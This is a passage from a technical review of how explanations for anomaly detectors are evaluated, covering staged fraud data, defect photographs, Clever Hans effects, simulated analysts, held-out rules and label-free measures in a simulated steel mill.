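| Planted value, payments | 5.15 | 3.41 | 6.21 | 7.37 |
| Uninformative field, accounting | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
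| Uninformative field, payments | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Explaining one column at a time found the inputs of the broken rule almost perfectly but ranked the output no better than chance, because the network rebuilds the output from the inputs. RESHAPE usually ranked the output first. Which method is better depends on whether the correct explanation is the output that looks wrong or the inputs that make it look wrong.

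On the planted values, explaining single columns did worse than a random order. Müller and colleagues explain that the planted values were random, so the network could not predict them from the other fields. RESHAPE did best but fell short of a perfect score. If the curve runs from the first rank to the last, a perfect score is 8 for the accounting records and 10 for the payments. On that assumption, RESHAPE ranked the planted field between second and third of nine on average in the accounting records, and about fourth of 11 in the payments.

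The task was also easy because each planted value, such as a posting key that no other record used, occurred nowhere else in the data. Counting how often each value occurs would have found it. RESHAPE's first step, the ranking by raw error, might have found it too, but Müller and colleagues did not score that step separately. They distinguish such values from unusual combinations of ordinary values, which they associate with fraud, but they used only the first kind when they planted values in accounting records and payments. RESHAPE's advantage is therefore better established for data-entry errors than for fraud.

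### Choosing an explainer on a simulated company

A company that wants to explain its own fraud alerts has no data marking which features are anomalous, so it can't use its data to compare explanation methods or choices of reference data. Tritscher, Wolf and colleagues (2024), in *Data Generation for Explainable Occupational Fraud Detection*, propose generating such data with a multi-agent simulation, in which many small programs with different roles interact to imitate a company's normal and fraudulent business. Because the simulation generates the frauds, it can also output the correct explanation for each one. The researchers score explainers on these frauds and use the results to choose and tune one for the unlabelled data. Tritscher, Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Occupational Fraud Detection through Agent-based Data Generation*, had used simulated company data in the same way to choose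 a detector's settings.

The framework assumes that explainers rank in the same order on the simulated company as on the real one, even if their scores differ. To test this, researchers need a second dataset whose correct explanations did not come from the simulation. They can then rank the explainers on each dataset and compare the two orders.

The ERPsim data are suitable because people made the business decisions and experts marked the features, and the data are included in the group's published code. On two datasets, Tritscher, Wolf and colleagues found that they could use their framework to distinguish good explainers from poor ones. This is encouraging, but the game is also a simulated company, and its fraudsters followed prepared scenarios. A stronger test would use real frauds that investigators had already reconstructed.

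The ranking of explainers may not always carry over. In the 2023 review, optimised references were the best choice for SHAP on the fraud data and the worst on the photographs. Two companies differ far less than invoices and photographs do, but a different mix of frauds could also change the ranking. If the simulated frauds mostly involved inflated prices, zeros might look like a good reference. A company whose employees steal through manual orders would then get an explainer that overlooks empty fields. Users could check for this by ranking the explainers separately for each type of simulated fraud.

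Real accounts sometimes come with written criticism by auditors, which could be another source of evidence. *Financial Audit Assistance using Misinformation Detection and Explanation* (2026) explains why a detector flagged one company's financial statements and matches the five features named in the explanation to adverse remarks in past audit reports. One feature was short-term provisions, the money a company sets aside for expected costs. All five remarks quoted as examples concern provisions, such as too little set aside for debts that customers may never pay. The paper matches remarks by accounting category, so a match can suggest questions for an auditor but can't confirm that this company's provisions were the problem.

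## Photographs with marked defects

Product photographs are easier to label than accounts because people can see a defect, such as a scratch on a screw, and draw around it. The most widely used collection, MVTec AD, has 5,354 photographs of 15 kinds of products and materials. Detectors train only on flawless examples, and every defective photograph in the test set comes with a mask marking the defect's pixels. An attribution gives each pixel a number, and researchers display these numbers as a heat map and compare it with the mask.

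### Measuring the overlap

The usual measure is intersection over union, also called the Jaccard score. It divides the number of pixels that are in both the mask and the explanation by the number that are in at least one of them. A heat map has no outline, so the researcher must first pick a threshold and count only the pixels above it. Suppose a defect covers 40 pixels:

| Pixels above the threshold | Of these, in the mask | In at least one | Overlap |
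|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 30 | 70 | 0.43 |
| 200 | 40 | 200 | 0.20 |

*Can I trust my anomaly detection system?* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2024) uses the best threshold for each photograph, which here gives 0.50. Finding that threshold requires the mask, so the paper's scores are the best each heat map could achieve. An inspector looking at a new product without a mask would have to guess the threshold.

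The same placement error lowers the score more when the defect is small. If an explanation marks a square of the right size but three pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 0.54 for a defect of 10 by 10 pixels and 0.14 for one of 4 by 4. *Are Foundation Models Ready for Industrial Defect Recognition?* (2025), which uses the same measure to test models that outline defects, also warns that missing a small defect lowers the score sharply.

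In some defects, something is missing, such as a part that was never fitted. A mask can only mark where the part should have been. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) treats the right form of explanation for these defects as an open question.

### A detector that rebuilds hazelnuts and screws

Rashid and colleagues used a VAE-GAN, an autoencoder trained together with a second network that learns to tell real photographs from rebuilt ones. The second network pushes the autoencoder to produce realistic images. The autoencoder should rebuild a cracked hazelnut without its crack, so the crack shows up as a difference between the original photograph and the rebuilt one.

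The detector takes the brightest of the three colour channels at each pixel, in the original and in the rebuilt image, and records the absolute difference. The anomaly score is the largest difference anywhere in the image, so a single badly rebuilt pixel can raise an alert. Rashid and colleagues chose the alert threshold on the test photographs themselves, which makes these results somewhat optimistic:

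| Product | Sound items passed | Defective items caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazelnuts | 37 of 40 | 62 of 70 | 90% |
| Screws | 31 of 41 | 97 of 119 | 80% |

Calling every screw defective would have been right 74% of the time.

### LIME and SHAP on the reconstruction error

Rashid and colleagues applied LIME to the reconstruction error:

1. Cut the photograph into 100 patches of similar colour.
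2. Make 5,000 copies, replacing a random selection of patches in each with the same patches from the rebuilt image.
3. Compute the mean squared difference between each copy and the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts this difference from the patches replaced. Each pixel gets the weight of its patch.

For SHAP they used the partition explainer, a version for images, also with 5,000 copies. It needs no patches in advance because it cuts the image into rectangles itself and keeps splitting those with the largest attributions.

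In this set-up, a copy differs from the original only in the replaced patches, so its squared difference is the sum of the errors in those patches. The patches do not interact, and the autoencoder never runs again. Apart from the sign, LIME's weight and the Shapley value for a patch both equal the patch's total squared error. Both methods therefore rank regions by raw error, and they can differ only in how they draw the regions and spread each total over the pixels. Rashid and colleagues found LIME slightly worse than SHAP and attributed this to LIME's fixed patches.

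Those patches also limit the score LIME can reach. The images measure 128 by 128 pixels, so a patch has 164 pixels on average. If a defect covers 16 pixels inside one patch, LIME can pick the right patch and still get an overlap of only 0.10.

The methods also explain the sum of the squared pixel errors, whereas the alert depends on the largest single error. Suppose the alert threshold is 0.3, a 10-pixel crack has an error of 0.5 at each pixel, and a slightly blurred 160-pixel patch has an error of 0.15 at each. Only the crack triggers the alert, but LIME ranks the blurred patch first because its squared errors sum to 3.6, compared with 2.5 for the crack. SHAP divides a region's total among its pixels, so it would rank the crack first once its rectangles were small enough.

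### Flagged for the wrong reason

Rashid and colleagues compared three set-ups: LIME with ordinary patches, LIME with patches cut along the outline of the mask, and SHAP. The second is unrealistic, because it gives away the answer, but it shows how much of LIME's error comes from the patches. They plotted each photograph's overlap against its anomaly score and then inspected the photographs by eye. These are some of the cases they describe:

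- On a hazelnut with a small surface crack, both methods found the crack.
- On another with a similar crack, the detector missed the defect, although both heat maps pointed to it.
- On a hazelnut with a small hole, LIME blamed the border. With patches that followed the mask, it found the hole, though not cleanly.
- On a hazelnut with a cut, both methods blamed the top of the image, which the autoencoder had rebuilt badly, and overlooked the cut.
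- On four screws that the detector had rightly flagged, the largest attributions were in areas without any defect.

*Can I trust my anomaly detection system?* concludes that the detector flagged some products for the wrong reason. The project page calls such cases "not uncommon", but the study gives neither a count nor an average overlap, so its examples don't show how common the problem is.

A low overlap also does not prove that the detector was wrong because, as with the staged frauds, the explanation may be at fault. For the hazelnut with the hole, the explanation was at least partly at fault, since changing only LIME's patches moved the attribution towards the defect. For the hazelnut with the cut, LIME and SHAP agree, but both add up the same errors, so their agreement is weak evidence.

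A simpler check would settle most cases for this detector. If no pixel inside the mask has an error above the alert threshold, something outside the mask raised the alert. Counting such photographs would have shown how often this happens, without LIME or SHAP. However, a defect can also disturb the reconstruction of other parts of the image, so it may have caused the errors outside the mask. Retouching the photograph to remove the defect and running the detector again would test this. If the alert persists, the defect was not needed to trigger it.

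### Clever Hans detectors

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching for unintended gestures from his trainer. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) looked for similar behaviour in three detectors. Kernel density estimation scores a photograph by its distance from the training photographs, while a deep one-class network measures distance in the features that a neural network computes from the image. The third detector is an autoencoder. They made heat maps with layerwise relevance propagation.

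Their Clever Hans score is the detector's ROC-AUC minus the cosine similarity between heat map and mask, both in percent. A high score means that the detector finds the defective products but its heat maps point elsewhere. The table shows the MVTec category with the highest score for each detector. The similarities follow by subtraction:

| Detector | Category | ROC-AUC | Similarity to the mask | Clever Hans score |
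|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimation | Wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 |
| Deep one-class network | Toothbrush | 96.4 | 20.4 | 76.0 |

A heat map that gave every pixel the same value would have a similarity of 20 for a defect covering 4% of the image, so the lowest of these similarities may be little better than no explanation.

The score is ambiguous in the same way as a low overlap, since a poor heat map would raise it too. But Kauffmann and colleagues also examined how each detector works, which gives evidence that doesn't depend on the heat maps. Distances between photographs become nearly equal when images have many pixels, and the researchers show mathematically that kernel density estimation then amounts to comparing a photograph with the average of the training set. Wood grain differs from that average in every plank, which explains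 why the heat map highlighted the grain instead of the small holes that were the defect.

The autoencoder's heat map shows each pixel's raw reconstruction error. On a bottle with a large contamination at its centre, most of the score came from fine details near the edge, because the autoencoder could rebuild the contamination more easily than those details. The heat map shows accurately where the errors are, but not which parts of the input caused the autoencoder to rebuild the edge badly.

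### Testing a heat map by changing the photographs

A stronger way to tell the two cases apart is to use the explanation to predict how the detector will fail, then test that prediction. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues did this with five MVTec categories in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), later published in a journal as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

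Their main detector, D2Neighbors, compares a photograph pixel by pixel with the most similar flawless ones. Its heat maps mostly highlighted the defects, but a noticeable share of the score came from the background. The researchers then split the score by level of detail as well as by pixel, and found that the background share came mostly from the finest detail, which is largely noise.

If the explanation was right, removing fine detail should hurt the detector even though the defects stay visible. To test this, they changed the method that shrinks the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels. The original method keeps single pixels and drops the rest, while the new one smooths neighbouring pixels together and gives a better image. They also tested PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that compares small parts of the image using features from a pretrained network:

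| Detector | F1 score, original shrinking | F1 score, smoother shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| D2Neighbors with a blur step | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| PatchCore with a blur step | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The share of defective products that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring every photograph before detection removed nearly all of the loss in performance. The prediction was correct and the repair worked, which is good evidence that the explanation was faithful and the detector was flawed. If the F1 score had not changed, the explanation would have been in doubt instead.

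Measuring overlap with the masks might not have revealed this problem, because the heat maps were mostly in the right place. However, the test concerns the detector's general behaviour and can't confirm the heat map of an individual photograph. The smoother images also lowered all the anomaly scores, so a new alert threshold might have recovered some of the missed defects, but a factory that had only updated its image software would have had no obvious reason to set one.

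### Comparisons with other heat maps

Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) followed up on the hazelnuts in *ShapBPT*, comparing LIME and SHAP's partition explainer with their own method, also called ShapBPT. Like SHAP's explainer, it estimates Shapley values, but it splits the image along the borders of similarly coloured areas instead of into rectangles. On 280 photographs, it had a clearly higher overlap with the mask than the other two at the best threshold. The methods differed much less clearly when the overlap was averaged over all thresholds (p = 0.009, against less than 10⁻²⁰⁰ at the best one), so the advantage partly depends on using the mask to choose the threshold.

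Part of the advantage may also arise because defects often have visible edges, so regions that follow edges tend to match the masks whatever the detector relied on. Rashid and colleagues argue that a detector that relies on the wrong part of the image does not bias the comparison, because all methods face the same conditions. But with such a detector, a method that ignored it and outlined visible objects would score better than one that explained it faithfully.

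Their experiment with an artificial model avoids this objection. They took 574 everyday photographs with a marked object and defined a model whose output is the share of the object's pixels left uncovered. This model relies only on the marked area, so any mismatch between that area and the explanation must come from the explanation. ShapBPT beat SHAP's rectangles here as well, at 100, 500 and 1,000 model evaluations. Its regions therefore help it recover what a model relies on, at least when that is a visible object.

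Outside product inspection, *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026), a pilot study, compared LIME and SHAP with Grad-CAM, which builds a heat map from a late layer of an image classifier. On blood smears with marked parasites, Grad-CAM overlapped most with the marks, at 0.79 for one species and 0.73 for the other. LIME and SHAP overlapped with each other by only 0.54, although they explained the same detections. Heat maps that disagree this much can't all be complete accounts of what the model used, and the study proposes sending such cases to a person. The detector was trained on labelled parasites, so the ranking may not hold for unsupervised detectors.

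Deletion tests do not need masks. They remove the highest-ranked pixels, much as Diop replaced features. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, ran deletion tests on classifiers of defect patterns on silicon wafers. When they filled the deleted pixels with zeros, heat maps from one network's attention weights scored 0.21, where lower is better, and Grad-CAM on three other networks scored 0.43 to 0.53. When they blurred the pixels instead, the order reversed. RISE covers random parts of the image and records the model's response. With zeros, it scored about 0.1 on all four networks, better than the methods that use the networks' internals, but it covers pixels much as the test does.

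## Simulated analysts and held-out data

Many datasets mark which records are anomalous but not which features are to blame, because drawing a mask on every defective photograph takes time and a row of sensor readings has no visible defect to outline. Researchers can still use these labels to test an explanation. They can show the blamed features to a classifier that stands in for the analyst and count how many it needs to recognise the anomaly. Or they can turn the explanation into a small model or rule and check whether it finds anomalies in held-out data, the records not used to build it.

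### A classifier in place of the analyst

Siddiqui and colleagues proposed the simulated analyst in 2015. An explanation in their study is an ordered list of features. The analyst sees one feature at a time and stops when sure that the record is an anomaly, so a good list starts with the most telling features. The test works as follows:

1. Take a labelled dataset and treat some of its classes as anomalous.
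2. For every possible subset of the features, train a random forest on the labelled records. It estimates the probability that a record is normal from those features alone.
3. Run an unsupervised detector and keep the true anomalies that it ranks in the top 10%.
4. For each of these, reveal the features in the order of the explanation. Count how many the forest needs before the probability of "normal" falls to a threshold.
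5. Average the counts for thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

Suppose the probability of "normal" is 0.60 after one feature, 0.25 after two, 0.15 after three and 0.05 after four. The simulated analyst then needs two, three or four features, depending on the threshold, and the list scores 3. Lower scores are better.

For the invoice with the mistyped total, a forest trained on invoice errors can recognise the error only when it has the quantity, the unit price and the total. Attribution B ranked those three fields first, so the forest needs only its top three features. Attribution A ranked the hour first and the quantity and unit price last, so the forest needs all five. The number of features needed therefore measures whether an explanation is correct, not whether it is faithful to the detector.

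### Which order worked best

Siddiqui and colleagues built more than 10,000 test sets from seven public datasets with 3 to 11 features. Their detector combined up to 45 Gaussian mixture models. They compared six ways of ordering the features:

| Method | How it orders the features |
|---|---|
| Independent marginal | By how improbable each value is on its own |
| Sequential marginal | Adds the feature that makes the chosen set least probable |
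| Independent dropout | By how much more probable the record becomes without the feature |
| Sequential dropout | Removes the feature whose removal helps most, then repeats |
| Random | At random |
| Optimal | Uses the simulated analyst itself to find the best set of each size |

The marginal and dropout methods all beat random order, often by a wide margin. The marginal methods were significantly better than the dropout methods on four of the seven datasets and never significantly worse. On the space shuttle data, the marginal methods came close to the optimum, while the dropout methods were closer to random.

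Siddiqui and colleagues suspect that dropout gives too weak a signal for choosing the first few features. Suppose a record has three independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their values are 4, 4 and 0. The individual probability densities of these values are 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.40, so the two extreme features stand out. But leaving out one extreme feature raises the density of the record by only 0.00005, because the other still makes the record very improbable. Small errors in the estimated densities could then change the order of the features.

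The experiments did not include SHAP, which appeared two years later. A Shapley value is an average that includes both the effect of adding a feature first, which the marginal methods measure, and the effect of adding it last, which dropout measures.

The sequential methods did no better than the independent ones on six of the seven datasets, even though they take combinations of features into account. On most datasets the optimal method needed little more than one feature, so there were few combinations to find. In a larger test on 620,000 network connections with 41 features, both marginal methods also needed about one feature on average.

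To separate the effect of the explanation method from that of the detector, Siddiqui and colleagues then gave the methods the simulated analyst's probabilities instead of the detector's. With these, the sequential marginal method nearly matched the optimum on all but one dataset and often beat the independent version. Much of its earlier shortfall therefore came from the detector, which differed from the analyst in which points it scored as unusual.

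### The area under the certainty curve

The count doesn't reflect how certain the classifier was at each step. In *Why is this an Anomaly?*, Mokoena (2019) gives an example with a threshold of 0.8 for the probability that the record is anomalous. One list produces the probabilities 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.82 as the features appear, and another produces 0.70, 0.75, 0.78 and 0.95. Both lists need four features to reach the threshold, but the average probability is 0.43 for the first and 0.80 for the second.

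Mokoena therefore plots the probability against the number of features revealed and uses the area under this curve, scaled to between 0 and 1. Mokoena also corrects two faults in the simulated analyst. Because anomalies are rare, a forest trained on all the data tends to predict "normal", so Mokoena trains 30 forests, each on equal numbers of normal and anomalous records. A forest trained on the record being explained, with its label, would classify it too easily, so Mokoena leaves that record out of the training data.

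The thesis compares two kinds of explanation. One searches for the features in which a detector's score is highest, using six detectors and four search methods. The other never consults a detector. It creates artificial outliers around the record and uses a standard feature selection method to find the features that best separate them from normal records. These are the areas for the best method of each kind:

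| Dataset | Random order | Best using a detector's scores | Best without a detector | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Concrete | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Gamma telescope | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Page blocks | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Space shuttle | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Wine | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Yeast | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

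Mokoena ranked all the methods and concluded that the ones that don't use a detector were better on average. The best methods of each kind scored almost the same, though the detector-based column shows the best of 24 combinations and the other column the best of only six. Since a method that ignores the detector can get a top score, a good score here is not evidence that a method explains the detector faithfully.

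The area also makes large differences look small. On the page block data, the classifier was 85% certain after seeing the first feature on the best list, compared with 42% after a random feature. The areas differ by only 0.05 because every list ends with the same complete set of features, where the curves must meet. For an analyst who stops after two or three features, the start of the curve matters much more than the area.

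### How a real analyst differs

The feature count treats every feature as equally easy to check, but an auditor can read an invoice total in a second and may need a day to get an answer from a supplier. The simulated analyst has also learned from hundreds of labelled examples of the same kind of anomaly, while a real analyst may be looking at the first case of a new fraud. Only studies with real analysts can show how much these differences matter.

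A more serious gap is that the test scores only true anomalies. Analysts spend much of their time on false alarms, and Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that their lists may not help analysts clear normal records sooner. The lists could even make this harder. In one of Mokoena's examples, a company's printers are unusually busy because it is the end of the month and payroll is due. A list ordered by how suspicious each value looks would start with the number of pages and put the date near the end, or leave it out. If the analyst then reported an innocent colleague, the test would not count the mistake.

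### PROTEUS: a small model tested on new records

*On Predictive Explanation of Data Anomalies* describes PROTEUS, which looks for one small set of features that explains all of a detector's alerts, including future ones:

1. Run the detector and label every record as anomalous or normal according to its output.
2. Make up to ten slightly altered copies of each anomaly, keeping only those that the detector also flags.
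3. Select at most ten features and train a classifier on them to reproduce the detector's labels.
4. Repeat the third step with many selection methods, classifiers and settings, and keep the best combination.

The researchers held out 30% of the records and used ROC-AUC to measure how well the classifier reproduced the detector's labels on them.

Their detectors were the isolation forest, the local outlier factor and LODA, which combines many simple histograms. The artificial data had 867 records with ten anomalies. Five features revealed the anomalies. The researchers added up to 95 irrelevant features after running the detectors, so they knew that no detector had used them.

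PROTEUS found almost all of the five relevant features. At least half of the features it selected were relevant, and its ROC-AUC on held-out records never fell below 0.96. On three real datasets with added irrelevant features, its lowest ROC-AUC was 0.80, for heart rhythm data with 2,570 features.

The researchers also tested Kernel SHAP as the feature selector, leaving the rest of PROTEUS unchanged. They averaged its attributions across the anomalies and kept the top ten features. SHAP missed many of the relevant features, the classifier trained on its features did worse on held-out records, and it was particularly sensitive to the number of irrelevant features. It was also the slowest method. They did not run LIME, noting that SHAP had outperformed it and that they knew of no successful use of LIME where one class is so rare.

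SHAP should give zero to a feature that the detector never received, so its poor result suggests that its values were noisy from sampling or that they explained a different model from the original detector. Averaging may also have hurt its result. Some anomalies were visible in two features and the others in a different three, so a correct attribution for one kind is partly wrong for the other. The comparison shows that averaged SHAP values are a poor way to choose features for a whole dataset, but it is only weak evidence about their quality for a single alert.

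### Why ten anomalies are too few

Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2024) extended this work in *AutoML for Explainable Anomaly Detection (XAD)*, distinguishing descriptive explanations, which cover only the records at hand, from predictive ones, which also hold for new records. A model can separate the known anomalies perfectly by memorising them and still fail on new ones.

With so few anomalies this happens easily. Seven of the ten anomalies in the artificial data would be in the 70% used for training. The chance that all seven fall on the same side of an irrelevant feature's median is 1 in 64, so this will happen by luck for one or two of the 95 irrelevant features. An explanation based on such a feature looks convincing, but the next anomaly is equally likely to fall on either side of the median.

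The test is also fragile because only three anomalies are left for it. If the classifier ranks two of them above every normal record and the third in the middle of them, the ROC-AUC drops from 1 to 0.83, so a single record can decide which method scores best.

Trying many combinations makes the performance estimate too optimistic, because the best of 1,800 results is partly due to luck. PROTEUS corrects for this. It also keeps each anomaly and its altered copies together when it splits the data, so that the classifier can't recognise a test anomaly from a copy in its training data. The sum of squared gaps between estimated and actual performance was 0.05 with both safeguards, and between 0.11 and 0.88 when one or both were missing.

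On the real datasets, the researchers could check which was right when the small model and the detector disagreed. When only the detector raised an alert, the record was normal about 50% of the time. When only the small model raised one, the record was a true anomaly about 18% of the time. The small model's disagreement with an alert is therefore a reasonable prompt to recheck it, but not enough to dismiss it.

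### Exathlon: rules for failures in computing jobs

Jacob, Song and colleagues (2021) treated explanations as rules and tested them in *Exathlon*, a benchmark built from data-processing jobs on a cluster running Apache Spark, which spreads large computations over several machines. They recorded 2,283 measurements every second and deliberately caused 97 anomalies of six types, such as sudden bursts of input, stalled input and failed processes. The labels give the type and time of each anomaly but not which features a correct explanation should name.

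The study compared three methods, using 19 of the measurements. MacroBase and EXstream contrast the anomalous period with normal data just before it and return a logical rule, such as a set of ranges the values must fall in. Neither needs access to the detector. The third method, LIME, explained an autoencoder's score.

In the easier test, Jacob and colleagues built a rule from part of an anomaly and applied it to the rest of the same anomaly and the normal data around it. In the harder one, they built rules from some anomalies of a type and applied them to others of that type, which could come from different jobs. Precision and recall here count points in time instead of features. The averages over the six types were:

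| Method | Precision, same anomaly | Recall, same anomaly | Precision, other anomalies | Recall, other anomalies | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacroBase | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 2.0 |
| EXstream | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| LIME | not scored | not scored | not scored | not scored | 245 |

MacroBase was better on the same anomaly, probably because it evaluates many more combinations of features. Both methods lost accuracy on other anomalies, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the fixed thresholds in the rules. "Input rate below 10" may describe a stalled job that normally receives 1,000 records a second, but it would also flag a healthy job that normally receives five. A condition such as "below a tenth of the usual rate" might work better across jobs.

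The averages hide large differences between types of anomaly. For bursts of input, MacroBase had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.92 on the same anomaly, but for failures of the process that coordinates a job, it had 0.13 and 0.11. These failures lasted about a minute, and the researchers had averaged the data over 15-second intervals, so there were only about four points per failure for building and testing a rule.

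LIME had no scores because it returned weights instead of a rule. Jacob and colleagues could still check whether LIME named the same features across different samples of one anomaly. They divided the effective number of distinct features across all the samples by the average number in one explanation, so 1 means that every explanation named the same features. LIME averaged 2.60, MacroBase 1.39 and EXstream 1.42. PROTEUS offers a way to score LIME on held-out data by training a small classifier on the features with the largest weights, but the result would also depend on the classifier.

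### A good rule with the wrong features

Suppose an explanation of a memory failure becomes the rule "memory above 90% and input rate below 10". On a held-out set with ten anomalies, the rule flags eight records, six of which are anomalies. Its precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and its recall is 6/10 = 0.60. With only ten anomalies, a 95% confidence interval for the recall runs from about 0.26 to 0.88.

Now suppose the detector looks at neither feature. It flags every record with a processing delay above 30 seconds, and jobs that are short of memory usually fall behind. It flags nine records, the same six anomalies and three normal ones, and one of these three also fits the memory rule. Both rules can then be scored against the true anomalies or against the detector's alerts:

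| Rule | Precision, anomalies | Recall, anomalies | Precision, alerts | Recall, alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory above 90% and input rate below 10 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Delay above 30 seconds | 0.67 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When explanations are scored against the true anomalies, the exact description of the detector does worse than a rule about two features the detector never uses. Scoring against the detector's alerts, as PROTEUS does, ranks the exact description first. But the memory rule still scores well, and an engineer without the exact description for comparison might accept that rule and try to fix false alarms by adjusting the memory limit.

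Changing the record would show whether the detector relies on memory or the input rate. If an engineer sets memory to 50% and the input rate to 100 but leaves the delay alone, the detector's score stays the same. Held-out data can't show this, because memory and delay rise together there too. The rule may still be useful for finding failures.

### Rules extracted from the detector

Another approach is to extract rules from the detector itself. In *Rule Extraction in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Model Explainability*, Barbado, Corcho and Benjamins (2019) did this for the one-class support vector machine, the type of detector that did best on the staged frauds. One of their methods draws a box around a cluster of normal records and turns its sides into a rule, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature. If the box also contains an outlier, the method splits the cluster and draws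 smaller boxes.

They require every rule to be 100% precise, measured against the detector's own output, and argue that test-set accuracy does not apply when nobody knows the true anomalies. They instead score the rules on whether people can understand them, how many cases they cover, whether they match the model's predictions and how much they differ from each other.

However, a rule with perfect precision on the records used to build it can still make errors on new ones. In the three-pipe example, where *x₃* = *x₁* + *x₂*, a box with *x₁* and *x₂* between 0 and 1 and *x₃* between 0 and 2 contains every normal record. If the training data include no anomalies inside the box, a rule that labels everything inside it normal has perfect precision on those data. The rule also labels the new record (0.5, 0.5, 2) normal because it lies inside the box, but the detector flags it because it breaks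 the sum. A held-out set would reveal such errors without any true labels, because the detector can label the new records.

### Retraining on the top-ranked features

ROAR tests feature rankings for image classifiers by removing features and retraining, and the same approach can be used for anomaly detectors. In *Enhancing interpretability and generalizability in extended isolation forests*, Arcudi, Frizzo and colleagues (2024) remove features one at a time, first from least to most important and then in the reverse order, and measure how well the detector finds the labelled anomalies after each step. The score is the area under the first curve minus the area under the second. A ranking therefore scores well if detection stays accurate when the lowest-ranked features are removed first but worsens quickly when the highest-ranked are.

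Their own method, which uses the structure of the forest's trees, did best on 8 of 11 real datasets. The comparison included a random forest trained to imitate the detector but left out SHAP, because even a faster version of it took too long on these datasets.

Retraining lets the detector compensate for a missing feature. If a dataset contains the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, removing the top-ranked one does not worsen detection, so that step adds nothing to a correct ranking's score. Isolation forests cause a further problem because their random splits also fall on irrelevant features. Removing these features can improve detection, so a ranking that accurately reflected how much the forest relied on them would score worse than one that put them last.

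## Evaluation without labels: a steel mill, heartbeats and machine sounds

Most of the tests so far need labelled anomalies, which many organisations don't have. Those organisations can still change the features an explanation identifies and see whether the anomaly score falls, check whether similar records get similar explanations, or compare the results with those of a second method. These checks work with any detector, but a poor explanation can pass each of them.

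### Four measures in a simulated steel mill

A cold rolling mill presses steel strip between rolls to make it thinner and harder. In *Assessment of Explainable Anomaly Detection for Monitoring of Cold Rolling Process*, Jakubowski, Stanisz and colleagues (2024) simulated a mill with four sets of rolls. They used physical equations to generate 20,000 records of 42 variables, such as rolling force and motor current. About 3% of the records were anomalous because of extra roll friction, weaker bearings or motors, or thinning that was wrongly divided among the rolls. They plan to repeat the work on a real mill.

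They trained eight detectors and explained each with SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals. A counterfactual is a nearby record with a much lower anomaly score, and its difference from the original record serves as the attribution. They judged the explanations by four measures:

| Measure | Calculation | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Replace 20 random features with baseline values, 100 times. Correlate the fall in the score with the summed attributions of the replaced features | Higher |
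| Stability | Make ten slightly altered copies of the record. Divide the change in the attributions by the change in the record and keep the largest ratio | Lower |
| Compactness | −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each feature's share of the total absolute attribution | Lower |
| Computing time | Seconds per explanation | Lower |

SHAP was the most faithful method for all eight detectors. LIME did reasonably well on tree-based detectors but poorly on autoencoders, where even the counterfactuals beat it. SHAP was also the most stable in most cases, though LIME matched it on three detectors when it could use all 42 features. Statistical tests at the 5% level supported SHAP's lead in both faithfulness and stability. Jakubowski and colleagues published the scores as plots without numerical values, so the exact size of that lead is not available.

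Reducing SHAP's reference data from 100 records to 20 made it much faster and did not lower its faithfulness. Counterfactuals took the longest.

The averages cover every anomaly in the validation data, including those a detector missed. The isolation forest found only 34% of the anomalies and none of the motor faults, so about two thirds of its explanations concern records that raised no alert. The simulator determined which variables each fault disturbed, but none of the four measures uses this information.

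### What the measures reward

The faithfulness measure depends on the baseline. In the three-pipe example, normal records satisfy *x₃* = *x₁* + *x₂*, and the anomaly is (0.5, 0.5, 2). Suppose the test replaces one feature at a time. With the baseline (1, 1, 2), replacing *x₁* or *x₂* lowers the score by 0.75 and replacing *x₃* changes nothing. With (0.5, 0.5, 1), only replacing *x₃* lowers the score. The resulting correlations are:

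| Attributions to *x₁*, *x₂*, *x₃* | Tested with baseline (0.5, 0.5, 1) | Tested with baseline (1, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, reference (0.5, 0.5, 1): 0, 0, 1 | 1 | −1 |
| SHAP, reference (1, 1, 2): 0.5, 0.5, 0 | −1 | 1 |
| LIME, small changes: −2, −2, 2 | 1 | −1 |

Each SHAP explanation gets a perfect score when the test uses the same reference as the explanation, and the worst possible score otherwise. Kernel SHAP also fits its attributions so that their sums match the detector's anomaly score when groups of features take reference values, which is nearly what the test measures. Some of SHAP's lead in the steel mill therefore probably comes from this similarity.

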